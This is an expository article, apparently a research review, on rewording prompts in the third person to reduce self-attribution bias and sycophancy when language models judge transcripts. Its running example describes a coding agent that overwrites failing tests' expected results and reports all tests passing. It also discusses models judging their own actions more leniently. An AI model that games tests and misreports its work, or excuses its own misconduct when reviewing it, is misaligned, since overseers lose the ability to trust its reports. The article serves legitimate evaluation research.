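# Third-person reframing of transcripts to reduce self-attribution effects in model judgments

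## What third-person reframing is and the two problems it is meant to solve

Third-person reframing means wording a language model's prompt so that the model's own work or its user's opinion appears to come from someone else. In one form, an experimenter shows a model a transcript that it produced, of a conversation or of an agent's steps, and presents it as the work of another agent. In the other, the experimenter presents the user's opinion as a third party's claim, so "I think the answer is B" becomes "someone thinks the answer is B".

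People now often ask models to judge conduct, including the models' own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that review their own code changes before anyone merges them, and assistants that decide whether an action they have just proposed is safe to carry out. These verdicts are useful only if they depend on what happened, but a model's verdict can also depend on whether it takes the conduct to be its own and whether the user has already voiced an opinion. Third-person reframing tries to remove both influences without changing the record of events.

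### How a chat model receives a conversation

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and similar small units. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, explains that chat models do the same. Developers train a base model on a huge body of text, then train it further on text in the form of messages. Each message has some content and a role, which names the speaker. Before the model receives the messages, software joins them into one sequence and inserts special tokens that show where turns begin and end. The format is a convention that can differ even between models built on the same base model. One chat model built on Mistral-7B uses markers that enclose the user's messages, while another uses markers that label each speaker. The software usually then adds a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model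 continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a published description of how its models should behave, lists five message roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs the model calls, for instance to run code. Many open models use only the system, user and assistant roles, and the system message usually comes first and tells the model how to act.

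The important detail for reframing is that the application, not the model, attaches these labels. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages the assistant never generated, and describes the user role as, among other things, a catch-all for data. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for programs that send requests to Claude models, the service keeps no conversation between requests by default. The application therefore sends the whole history each time, and the earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude.

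The application labels text as the model's own by placing it in an assistant turn, and the model ordinarily has no separate record to check that label against. An experimenter can move a model's output from an assistant turn to a user turn in a new conversation, or put another model's output in an assistant turn, without changing the text.

A transcript pasted as a log may show what an agent did but not the reasoning that led to it. Some models reason at length before they act, but OpenAI does not expose this reasoning to developers except potentially as a summary, and Anthropic returns it in a separate block whose text is empty unless the request asks for a summary.

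Moving text into a user message can also change its authority. Under OpenAI's rules, unquoted text in a user message has authority to instruct the model, but quoted text, assistant messages and tool messages do not. If an experimenter pastes in a log without quotation marks or some other boundary, the model could mistake a line such as "now delete the old file" for a request.

Experimenters are also limited in where they can insert text. A "prefill" is text placed in the last assistant message, which the model then continues as though it had begun the reply itself. Anthropic accepts prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and prefilled requests to newer models return an error. Experimenters can still insert text in an earlier assistant turn.

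### An agent that edits its tests

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a model that works by calling tools, to make a program pass its tests. The program converts dates, and three of its twelve tests fail. The agent tries a fix, but the same three tests still fail. It then opens the test file, replaces the three expected results with the program's current output, runs the tests again and reports that all twelve pass. The transcript contains the programmer's request in a user turn, the agent's remarks and tool calls in assistant turns, and the test results in tool messages.

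Somebody who wants the model's verdict on this could ask for it in several ways:

| Question | Where the log stands | Author, as the prompt presents it | Opinion already voiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why did you cheat?" | Earlier in the same conversation | The model | The user's: it was cheating |
| "Was what you did acceptable?" | Earlier in the same conversation | The model | None |
| "Here is a log of an agent's work. Was what the agent did acceptable?" | In a user turn of a fresh conversation | Nobody in particular | None |
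| "Here is a log of another AI's work. Was what it did acceptable?" | In a user turn of a fresh conversation | Another AI | None |
| "A colleague says this agent cheated. Is that right?" | In a user turn of a fresh conversation | Nobody in particular | A colleague's: it was cheating |

A fault-presupposing question, such as "Why did you cheat?", assumes the wrongdoing and leaves only the reason open, so a model that answers it directly has accepted the charge. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026 partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

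Instead of asking a model "Was what you did acceptable?", an evaluator can paste in the log without naming its author and ask about what "the agent" did. This keeps the log's wording but changes where it appears. Labelling the pasted log as another AI's is a smaller change, because it alters only the stated author.

The colleague's complaint belongs to the other manipulation, reattributing the opinion. To test that properly, an experimenter needs to compare it with a question missing from the table, "I think this agent cheated. Is that right?", asked about the same pasted log, so that only the holder of the opinion differs. The complaint and "Why did you cheat?" differ in more than grammatical person. The log's place and apparent author also change, and "Why did you cheat?" assumes the verdict that the complaint asks for. If the answers to those two differed, nobody could tell which change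 was responsible.

Each manipulation addresses a different problem. Reattributing the opinion is meant to reduce sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer toward what the user says or seems to want without a reason that bears on the truth. In a dispute about conduct, the model typically does this by yielding to an accusation.

The test-editing log alone is not enough to detect this error, because the agent really did tamper with the tests. A model that confesses may have read the log carefully or may simply be agreeing with an annoyed user. Detecting the error also requires a log in which the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose the programmer had explained that three tests still expected an old date format and asked the agent to update them, and the agent made the same edits. If the user then asks "Why did you cheat?", the model should politely correct the user. A model that apologizes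 for cheating has given in to the accusation.

Re-presenting the transcript is meant to address the opposite problem, in which a model excuses its own action. The log that records actual misconduct is the useful test here. If the model calls the edits a reasonable fix when they appear in its own turns, but tampering when they appear in a pasted log, its verdict has changed even though the conduct is the same. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias, meaning that a model rates the same action as safer or more correct when the prompt presents it as the model's own.

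Sycophancy pushes the model's judgment toward the user's apparent view, whether that is approval ("nice work, that was fine, wasn't it?") or an accusation, while self-attribution bias always pushes it toward leniency. The two can therefore cancel out when the user accuses the model. Re-presenting a transcript in a fresh conversation to remove the apparent authorship may also remove some social pressure, because the new conversation omits the user's earlier complaints unless the experimenter copies them across.

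Psychologists have described comparable patterns in people. *Actor-observer bias* (Greene, 2020) summarizes the idea that people explain their own actions by circumstances and other people's by character, though later researchers have challenged how general this asymmetry is. *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson) reports a case of choice-supportive bias, in which students later credited more good features to the roommate or job candidate they had picked. *Memory attributions for choices* (Henkel and Mather, 2007) found that memory favored the option people believed they had chosen, even when they were wrong about it. Both findings concern distortions of memory, but a model with the full log in its prompt doesn't have to rely on memory, so a similar pattern in its ratings could have quite different causes.

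### Attribution and origin

A prompt can convey authorship explicitly or implicitly. Explicit attribution states who wrote something, as in "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this". Implicit attribution comes from the structure of the conversation. For example, a patch (a proposed code change) in an earlier assistant turn looks like the model's own work even if nobody says who wrote it. If a log of actions appears in the model's own turns, the question "Was what you did acceptable?" combines both kinds, because the word "you" also attributes the actions to the model.

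Khullar and colleagues' prompts show how little wording implicit attribution requires. In their "previous turn" format, the patch appears as an earlier assistant message and the user asks the model to rate "the above patch". In the baseline format, the user supplies the patch in a new conversation and calls it a proposed patch. Neither request names an author. The instruction does refer to "your patch" in the "same turn" format, where the model writes a patch and rates it in a single response.

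Content is on-policy when the judging model generated it, and off-policy when another model or a person did. An experimenter can vary this independently of attribution, which is who appears to have written the content. For example, a model's own patch is still on-policy when it is pasted into a user turn as an anonymous proposal. A human programmer's patch is off-policy even if it appears in an assistant turn or is falsely labeled as the model's work.

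If a model reasoned before writing a patch and the experimenter replays the patch without the reasoning, the model is no longer continuing exactly the text it produced. Khullar and colleagues accept that such replays are not strictly on-policy.

The origin of a text matters because a model might respond to familiar features of its own writing even when nothing labels the text as its own. Self-recognition is the ability to tell one's own outputs from others' without being told. Self-preference is scoring one's own outputs above others' of equal quality. Without the equal-quality condition, a strong model may favor its own answers simply because they are better. Tests of self-attribution bias avoid this problem by comparing ratings of the same action under two presentations, so the action's quality cannot explain a difference.

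### Flip rate and AUROC

Studies of yielding often report a flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after a challenge. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the user replies to each answer with "I don't think that's right". If the model then abandons 20 of its 80 correct answers, the flip rate is 20/80, or 25%. The 20 initially wrong answers are excluded because abandoning them may be an improvement. Models can also change their answers when simply asked twice, so a flip alone doesn't prove sycophancy. To attribute flips to the user's disagreement, an experimenter should also measure how often answers change after a neutral request to answer again.

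A common measure for ratings is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose an agent repaired the program honestly in three logs like the one above and tampered with the tests in three others. A model rates how acceptable the conduct was, from 0 to 10. When it reads the logs in fresh conversations, it gives the honest ones 9, 8 and 7 and the dishonest ones 5, 3 and 2. The honest log scores higher in all nine possible pairs of an honest and a dishonest log, so the AUROC is 9/9 = 1.

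Now suppose that the same logs appear as the model's own work. The honest ones again receive 9, 8 and 7, but the dishonest ones receive 8, 6 and 3. The honest log rated 9 outscores all three dishonest logs. The one rated 8 outscores two and ties one, which counts as 2.5, and the one rated 7 outscores two. The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUROC of about 0.83. The model is now more lenient toward the dishonest logs, so its ratings separate the two groups less well.

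However, AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If presenting the logs as the model's own had raised all six original ratings by one point, to 10, 9 and 8 for the honest logs and 6, 4 and 3 for the others, the AUROC would still be 1. But an operator who accepts any log rated 6 or higher would now accept a case of tampering that had previously scored 5. To detect leniency that raises all ratings equally, an experimenter also has to measure the average change in the ratings.

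## Experiments that attribute the user's opinion to someone else

When a user's opinion sways a model, the simplest remedy is to attribute the opinion to someone else. In the dispute over the edited tests, "I think this agent cheated" would become "a colleague thinks this agent cheated". Researchers have mostly tried this rewording on exam and quiz questions, where they can check whether a model abandons a known right answer, so their results apply to judgments about conduct largely by analogy.

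### "I believe" against "they believe"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven small open models from different developers, each with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic subjects. The plain prompt contained only the question and its four options. The other prompts added an opinion, which was always wrong. When the prompt added a first-person opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the suggested wrong option 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

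Sycophancy doesn't account for all of the 63.7%. A model that ignored the user and guessed at random would still pick the named option a quarter of the time. The figure also isn't a flip rate, because it includes questions that the models could not answer in the first place.

The experimenters next gave the opinion's holder a level of expertise. In the first-person version, users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts in the subject and then stated their belief. In the third-person version the prompt described such a person and reported what "they believe". Wang and colleagues report that sycophancy was 13.6% higher on average in the first person. The figure must mean percentage points, because a relative change of 13.6% would come to only about 8 points, and the gaps in their appendix are much larger. Averaged over the seven models, the rates of agreement with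 the wrong opinion are:

| Stated expertise | User's opinion | Third party's opinion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62.8% | 43.5% | 19.3 |
| Intermediate | 60.9% | 46.2% | 14.6 |
| Advanced | 62.3% | 48.1% | 14.2 |

All seven models agreed less with the third party than with the user at every level, so the direction of the effect is clear for models of this kind. But the rewording did not remove the opinion's influence. When a beginner described in the third person named a wrong option, Llama 3.1 8B chose it 23.9% of the time, more than twice the average for the other two wrong options, which it chose 19.6% of the time combined.

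Wang and colleagues conclude that the models ignore expertise, but their rates support this only where users describe themselves. Among the four of seven models that were trained to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, agreement with the user was about the same for beginners (58%) and advanced experts (56%). Agreement with a third party rose from 35% for beginners to 44% for advanced experts. Third-person wording therefore reduced agreement by 23 percentage points for beginners but only 12 for advanced experts.

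### Reading the answer layer by layer

The same paper examines where in the model the opinion takes effect. A model of this type passes its input through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), each of which revises a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Normally, only the last hidden state is turned into an answer. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

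This yields a raw score for each of the options A to D at every layer. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the favorite gets 1 and the least favored option gets 0:

decision score of an option = (its raw score − lowest raw score) / (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

For example, if the raw scores for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 1 and 3, B gets 1, C gets 0 and A gets (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. The experimenters tracked two of these scores through the layers, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer the user had named.

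In Llama's first ten layers, neither answer had a clear lead, with or without an opinion in the prompt. The two conditions separated between layers 16 and 19. The right answer pulled ahead when the prompt had no opinion, but the user's wrong answer pulled ahead when it did. In that case, the right answer never had a strong lead at any layer. The paper's title describes truth as being overridden, but here the opinion seems to have kept the right answer from emerging in the first place.

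The experimenters also compared the model's probabilities for every possible next token under the two prompts, not just for the four options. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. It stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose steeply only near the end, after the preference between the two answers had shifted. Wang and colleagues interpret this as two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in how the model represents the prompt. But both measurements pass through the model's output step, so neither would show an earlier influence in a form that step does not pick up.

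To test for cause and effect, they used activation patching, which means recording the model's hidden state at one layer on one prompt and inserting it at the same layer on another. When they inserted Llama's state from the plain question into a run with the user's opinion, sycophancy fell by 36%. The reverse swap raised sycophancy on plain questions to 47%. They made these swaps where the divergence was greatest, at layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the hidden state that late comes close to replacing the answer itself, so the swaps confirm that the late layers carry the difference but are weak evidence of where it arises.

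The divergence from the plain question was similar for first-person and third-person opinions until about layer 24, after which the first-person curve rose faster and ended much higher. The experimenters also compressed the late hidden states into a few dimensions and compared the average position of each group of prompts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite directions. Prompts with the same pronoun clustered together regardless of the level of expertise. In Llama, the first-person and third-person groups with advanced expertise had a similarity of −0.04.

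Late-layer representations differ much more between "I" and "they" prompts than between novice and authority prompts. Some of that difference would follow from the wording alone. Wang and colleagues patched only between prompts with and without an opinion, not between first-person and third-person prompts, so it remains unclear whether the difference in representations causes the lower agreement.

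### Changing the pronoun but keeping the user

Changing "I believe" to "They believe" changes both the pronoun and the person who holds the opinion. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute varied the pronoun alone. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into matching statements, including "I believe that..." and "The user believes that...", which both attribute the opinion to the user. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two grader models scored each reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and related faults.

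Replacing "I" with "the user" made a small difference. In the team's statistical model, where a higher coefficient means more sycophancy, first-person statements scored 0.88, "the user" statements 0.66, and plain questions −2.93. The team then tried the rewording as a remedy, instructing each model to repeat the message with "the user" in place of "I" before answering. That lowered the coefficient from 1.42 to 1.19, whereas telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.73. In a parallel test, having the model first turn the statement into a question lowered the coefficient the most, from 1.13 to 0.16.

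The models differ from Wang's, and the graders scored the manner of each reply because the questions had no right answers. Still, the result makes it more likely that most of the gap between "I believe" and "they believe" comes from moving the opinion to another person. Rewriting the user's message in the third person, while still attributing the opinion to the user, would therefore probably have little effect.

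### Who the third party is

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families on about 42,000 trivia and science questions, each with one short, checkable answer. The models received each question alone, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect opinion. The opinions came in 21 wordings. Some varied the user's confidence or claimed expertise, while others attributed the claim to a friend, an expert, an article or ChatGPT.

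A wrong claim from an unnamed expert ("An expert in this area said the answer is X") lowered average accuracy by 0.16, from about 0.57 to 0.41. Only one other wording lowered it more. The user's own "I think the answer is X" and "My friend said that the answer is X" both lowered it less. Among the outside sources, a claim credited to ChatGPT helped least when it was right, and it also did less harm when it was wrong. As in Wang's experiment, the user's stated expertise made little difference, changing accuracy by at most 0.02. The models apparently give weight to expertise when the user attributes it to someone else, but hardly any when users claim it for themselves, although they can verify neither claim.

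The only wording that lowered accuracy more than the expert's was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It cut accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. This could mean that the model defers to an opinion when the opinion is partly its own, but repeating X is also a correct answer to the question, because the prompt has just said that "we" think X. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may turn the task into continuing a given scenario. Their results by difficulty also suggest that the closing question accounts for most of the effect. On the hardest questions, a correct opinion in this wording brought accuracy to 0.70. When the prompt began with "We think" but ended "What do you think the answer is?", accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.52, the same as with "I think".

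Seo tested only open-weight models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar comparison on four recent commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra). They used a harder successor to MMLU and kept only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. They then added a claim that the answer was the wrong option another model had judged most plausible. The claim came from the user ("I believe the answer is..."), from somebody with no credentials (a friend, or "someone else" the user had asked), or from a source with apparent authority, such as a professor or a textbook.

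The models followed the user more often than the friend or stranger, which agrees with Wang's result. They followed the professor and the textbook far more often than the user. When a prompt had the user back one wrong answer and a credible source back another, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave its accuracy as 90% than when it gave 50% or 20%.

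The order of influence is similar when the user expresses no view. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that a group of friends, experts or other language models had unanimously answered a yes-or-no question. The group was right half the time, so its answer carried no information overall. When nine experts gave a wrong answer on a reading-comprehension test, the models gave the same answer in 37% of cases, compared with 16% when nine language models gave it. Friends had about the same influence as language models. On a set of moral judgments, the task closest to a verdict on conduct, the rates were 64% for experts and 39% for language models. The models also disagreed with that dataset's answers more often when they weren't shown a group's answer, so they would have made some of these errors anyway.

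In a second test, one human and one language model disagreed. Models rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved toward a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. When the human was a friend instead of an expert, 28% to 40% of the changes were toward the friend and the rest were toward the other language model.

The weight models give a third-person claim therefore depends on its source. They give a friend's or stranger's claim less weight than the user's, and an expert's more. Merely attributing a claim to someone may also add some weight, since *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that every model it tested preferred information with a stated source to information without one. In the dispute over the edited tests, "a colleague says this agent cheated" might soften the accusation, while "our senior security reviewer says this agent cheated" could well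 strengthen it.

### A third party's claim is also evidence

A model has good reason to respond to other people's claims, because they are often informative. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. Someone who gets such questions right 80% of the time then says B. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply the odds of B against A by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds go from 3:7 to 12:7, which makes B the more likely answer at about 63%. If the person is right only half the time, the multiplier is 1 and the odds should stay the same. The multiplier depends only on the person's reliability, so it is the same for the user as for anyone else who is equally reliable.

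Reattributing an opinion does not give a neutral baseline, because the reworded prompt still contains a claim that the model may have reason to move toward. A shift toward the user would be sycophantic only to the extent that the model gives the user more weight than someone equally well informed. Some of the shift may be reasonable, since users can have relevant knowledge.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, built their measure of sycophancy on this argument. Their three tasks have no certain answer: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether a behavior is acceptable in a given culture. A model first states a probability with no opinion in the prompt. It does so again when the prompt says that a person with a common first name believes the outcome, and a third time when "I" replaces the name. The first step measures the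 pull of anybody's opinion and the second what the user adds. Atwell's team measured both as changes in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the stated probability:

| Model | Shift toward a named third party | Further shift toward the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
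| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |

From a starting probability of 50%, a shift of GPT-4o mini's size would bring it to 58% if a stranger held the opinion and to about 60% if the user did. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures are 48% and 63%. Third-person wording would thus remove practically all of the opinion's influence on Llama 3.2 3B but only about a fifth of it on GPT-4o mini, which responds to almost anyone's opinion. For some models, the split between the general effect of an opinion and the added effect of it being the user's is less stable than the table suggests. When the experimenters averaged five sampled answers per item, GPT-4o mini's pattern held, but the user-specific effect became the larger one for Claude Haiku 4.5.

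Atwell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using a third party as the control. A user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it. If the model infers this, the third-party condition already includes some sycophancy, and the experiment underestimates the added effect of attributing the opinion to the user. The same ambiguity affects every experiment that uses "my friend said" as a neutral source. People often say "My colleague says this agent cheated" when they agree with the colleague.

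Shapira and colleagues tested whether models give the user's opinion extra weight in order to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would ever see it. The user's wrong belief moved the answers by about the same amount in both cases. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would read the reply and could act on this when it affected their score. These results count against the idea that models yield to satisfy a user who is watching. Approval may still have helped form the habit, because a tendency that developers rewarded in training could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

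### What weaker deference costs

When the opinion is always wrong, as in Wang's experiment, any loss of influence looks like an improvement. Seo and colleagues avoided this by also supplying correct opinions and sorting the results by whether the model had been right on its own. Averaged over models and topics, the models abandoned 19.5% of their initially correct answers when the opinion was wrong and corrected 52.8% of their initially wrong answers when it was right. At these rates, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right unaided would abandon about 12 correct answers if given wrong opinions, or correct about 21 of its 40 errors if given right ones.

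Weaker wordings have less influence whether the user is right or wrong, and users who said they were "not very sure" had the least. On the hardest questions, a correct suggestion in that form raised accuracy only to 0.38, compared with 0.50 or a little more for a plain "I think". Whether weakening an opinion helps therefore depends on how often the opinion is right and how often the model is wrong without it. Larger models were better at keeping correct answers when given a wrong opinion, but no better at finding their own mistakes when the opinion was also wrong.

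The commercial models show the same trade-off. Shapira and colleagues gave each model suggested answers to questions it had already answered. Half were wrong answers to questions it had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything, adopting 78% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 98% when they came from a credible source. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of the user's suggestions, which makes it look much less sycophantic, but it adopted only 27% of the credible source's. It hardly distinguished between the two and passed up many corrections that it should have accepted. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to follow reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The decline in following reliable sources was closely correlated with the decline in following the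 user (0.87 for the commercial models).

Part of the reason may lie in the models' internals. Shapira and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two models that Wang's team had examined layer by layer. They looked for weights (individual parameters) that supported yielding to the user and set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in ten million. The models then yielded less, and their general abilities changed little. They also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, although the researchers had selected the weights without using examples of such sources. When the researchers selected weights again using only prompts with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection on fresh samples of user prompts gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviors share only some of their weights.

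Weaker deference could cause the same problem in a dispute about conduct. A model that rejects a colleague's false accusation against the agent that updated outdated tests may also reject that colleague's true accusation against the agent that tampered with its tests.

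## Experiments that rename the model or take the dispute out of the conversation

An experimenter can keep the disputed claim the same and change the model's role in the exchange, rather than change who holds an opinion. In the dispute over the edited tests, the programmer might still write "I think you cheated", but the agent would have been told that its name is Andrew. Or a model could read the agent's defense and the programmer's accusation side by side in a new conversation and decide which is right.

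### Five rounds of pushback

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON Bench, a set of 500 conversations in which a user presses a model over five turns. In 100 of them, the prompt assigns the model one side of a debate, for example that hydroelectricity is sustainable. After each of the first four replies, the user says "I do not agree with your argument" and asks for the model's thoughts again, without giving a reason. In another 200, the user's question assumes a stereotype, and in the last 200 it contains a false factual premise. In both of these sets, the user argues back, for example by citing personal experience.

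GPT-4o judged whether each reply kept to the expected position. "Turn of flip" is the number of turns a model holds that position before first leaving it, so a model that never leaves it scores 5. "Number of flips" counts every switch between holding and not holding the position. A model that holds its position for two turns, drops it in the third and then returns to it for good scores 2 on both measures. When the prompt only called the model a helpful assistant, Qwen2.5 7B held its side of a debate for 0.83 turns on average and switched 2.63 times. The 72B version held for 4.90 turns and almost never switched.

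### "You are Andrew"

Hong's team then tried to make the models hold their positions more firmly by giving them a new name. In the Andrew prompt, they told the model that it was Andrew, an independent thinker who values honesty and critical reasoning. For the debates, they called the assigned position "Andrew's stance" and asked for Andrew's opinion, but told the model to "answer using first-person pronoun as Andrew".

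The team calls this a third-person perspective and modeled it on distanced self-talk, in which people refer to themselves by name. But both Andrew and the user who disagrees with him still say "I". The prompt renames the model but still attributes the opinion to the user, whereas Wang and colleagues attributed it to another person without renaming the model.

The paper's headline result is that the Andrew prompt reduced sycophancy in debates by up to 63.8%. This matches Qwen2.5 7B's rise from 0.83 turns to 4.02, expressed as a share of the five-turn maximum. However, the helpful-assistant prompt says nothing about independence or honesty, so that comparison changes the model's described character as well as its name. A fairer baseline is another of the team's prompts, which gives the same description to "you". The table shows how many turns four of the models held their position under that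 prompt and then under the Andrew prompt:

| Model | Debates | Stereotypes | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.10 → 4.02 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 1.83 → 1.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.36 → 3.87 | 2.85 → 2.60 | 2.00 → 1.74 |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 → 4.83 | 1.49 → 1.78 | 3.25 → 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.59 → 4.74 | 2.69 → 3.13 | 3.08 → 3.43 |

Across the eleven models given these prompts, the average in debates rose from 3.67 turns to 4.59. Most of the gain came from models that had given way early, since GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had little room to improve. On false premises, nine of the eleven did slightly worse as Andrew, though no model's scores differed significantly between prompts.

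One plausible explanation is that the debate prompt makes the position part of the character. A model playing Andrew, who argues that hydroelectricity is sustainable, would break character by giving in. The false-premise prompts assign no stance, so a model can accept the user's mistake without breaking character.

Adding an instruction against sycophancy to the Andrew prompt made almost no difference in debates, where the average went from 4.59 to 4.62. It helped much more with stereotypes, raising GPT-4o from 1.78 to 2.82 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 3.13 to 3.95. But the two models scored 2.97 and 3.88 with the same instruction and no new name, so the name contributed little. The instruction printed for the stereotype setting includes the phrase "focus on ethical reasoning", which may simply have directed the models' attention to the stereotype.

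The published prompts also seem to contain copying errors. For debates, the anti-sycophancy prompt is identical to the plain "you" prompt. If the models received the prompts as published, the difference between those two conditions is noise, and for Llama 3.1 8B that difference is more than a full turn (2.81 versus 1.76).

### When changing one's mind is right

A high debate score on SYCON Bench shows that a model kept its position, which is good only if it had no reason to change it. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object that the benchmark counts every change of position as a flip and never tests whether a model updates when it should. They add that the user in the debates makes no claim of their own, so the model has nothing to endorse or flatter.

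To see what this could hide, they ran GPT-5.6 Luna through 55 conversations in which the user presents valid new evidence partway through. They scored the transcripts by SYCON's rules, treating the model's first answer as the position to hold, and again with their own judge, which reads the whole conversation. Under SYCON's rules, the model flipped in 25 conversations, but their own judge rated 14 of these as sound. In nine of the 30 conversations without a flip, their judge found that the model had accommodated the user without changing sides.

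These conversations differ from SYCON's, where the user offers no valid evidence, so the rescoring doesn't show that the original debate scores are wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues do not dispute that flips measure persistence. But their objection limits what we can conclude from the Andrew result, because nobody tested whether a model named Andrew would also resist a good argument. A model may also have an honest reason to change its position in SYCON's debates, because the experimenters assigned its side, on topics they selected for being less polarized, and they count a neutral reply as abandoning that side.

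FIGS also tests recent models against a simulated user who adapts to their replies. Telling a model to put accuracy first, without renaming it, cut the share of sycophantic conversations from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The judge never found a model refusing to update on good evidence, with or without the instruction. Shapira and colleagues, however, found that instructions against sycophancy made models less willing to follow reliable sources. The results may differ because FIGS users supply facts or reasons that the model can assess, whereas Shapira's sources only asserted an answer.

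In a separate set of conversations, the accuracy instruction increased how often Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings or circumstances, from 5.5% to 41.8% of conversations.

### Both answers side by side

Andrew still has to reply to the person who disagrees with him. When a model had failed to challenge a false premise, Hong's team also asked it directly whether the premise was true or false. It correctly answered "false" in 51% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the model had the knowledge it needed but hadn't used it in the conversation.

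Kim and Khashabi (2025) made a fuller comparison in *Challenging the Evaluator*. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets and gave their reasoning. The experimenters then selected questions on which another model had given a different answer, aiming for a sample in which the first model was right half the time. Whenever the first model was wrong, the other model was right.

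In the conversational version, the other model's answer and reasoning arrived as the user's next message. In the side-by-side version, a new prompt contained the question and both answers, labeled only as the first and second response, and asked which was correct. The table shows how often each model switched to the other answer, first in conversation and then side by side:

| Model | Abandoned a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
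|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% → 22.3% | 45.6% → 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% → 13.4% | 49.0% → 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% → 16.3% | 48.1% → 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% → 56.1% | 80.3% → 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% → 35.7% | 46.6% → 54.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% → 43.4% | 91.6% → 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% → 25.7% | 80.6% → 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% → 35.5% | 89.1% → 71.3% |
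| Average | 45.2% → 31.1% | 66.4% → 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models gave up fewer right answers when they saw the competing answers side by side than when a user disagreed in conversation, although DeepSeek V3's differences could be chance. GPT-4o mini gave up more. Kim and Khashabi conclude that conversation makes models easier to persuade, and they recommend that users who want to correct a model open a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation.

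The benefit is smaller than the first column suggests, because the models also accepted fewer valid corrections. If half the initial answers were right, the averages imply a final accuracy of about 62% side by side and 61% after the user's challenge. Only Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout became clearly better at telling good challenges from bad ones. The gap between the rate of correcting wrong answers and the rate of abandoning right ones grew from 11 points to 26 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 22 to 36 for Scout. It changed by less than 4 points for the other six models, which mostly became either more or less willing to switch, regardless of which answer was right.

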